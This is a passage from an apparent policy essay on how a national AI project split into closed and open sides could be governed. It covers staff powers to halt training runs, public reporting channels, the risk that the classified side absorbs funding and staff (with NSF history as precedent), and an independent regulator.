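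The centralised project could act fastest, provided someone inside found the flaw. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through a designated colleague. They would have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within about an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board and the White House would hear within several more hours. The project could copy CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

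The university team would have none of these powers. Members without clearances might never have used the model, and members with them could not publish without permission. The project would therefore need a public address where outsiders could send reports, and a duty to answer them by a deadline. The board would need authority over models already in use as well as over training and new internal uses.

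### Whether the closed side would take over

Critics of a divided effort expect the closed side to absorb the whole effort's money, staff and authority, whatever the original plan. It would have the expensive machines, the urgent deadlines and the President's attention. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a centralised project might recruit many or most of the companies' staff. It might also use emergency powers to take so much computing that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute how far those powers go. In its last stages, Belfield's plan would merge the remaining frontier projects into the allied one.

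NSF similarly lost work to other agencies before it opened. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, proposed a single civilian foundation for basic, medical and military science, with a first-year budget of $33.5 million. Congress took five years to agree on a law. By then the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and NIH had taken over much of the work, and NSF's first full-year budget was $3.5 million. AI Forge, NSF's main new safety programme, may be an early sign of the same shift, since it serves national security and frontier companies helped to set its questions.

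Supporters can reply that a large closed programme may bring open research more money than it would otherwise get. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress more than tripled NSF's budget in a year, to about $134 million. If a national AI programme cost $20 billion a year and the law reserved 3% for open safety research, as NIH did for ethics in the Human Genome Project, researchers would get $600 million, close to what NSF now spends on all AI. The law would also have to reserve a share of the computing, because grants are of limited use to researchers who cannot buy chips.

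Staff are harder to keep in a secured programme. Joint appointments would let researchers spend part of the week at the secure site without giving up their university posts. But they would still have to keep the site's secrets, and might hesitate to publish on related subjects. Some researchers would have to stay outside the programme entirely so that they could speak freely.

Authority is the hardest to protect, because the people who hold a secret also decide who can know enough to challenge them. The government's handling of the December 2026 cryptographic weaknesses showed how quickly outsiders can be left guessing. A legal right to publish by default would help, but it would not let the open side order a repair. Congress could give that power to a regulator separate from both sides, as it did for nuclear energy in 1974, though a president might still be able to dismiss the regulator's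 members.
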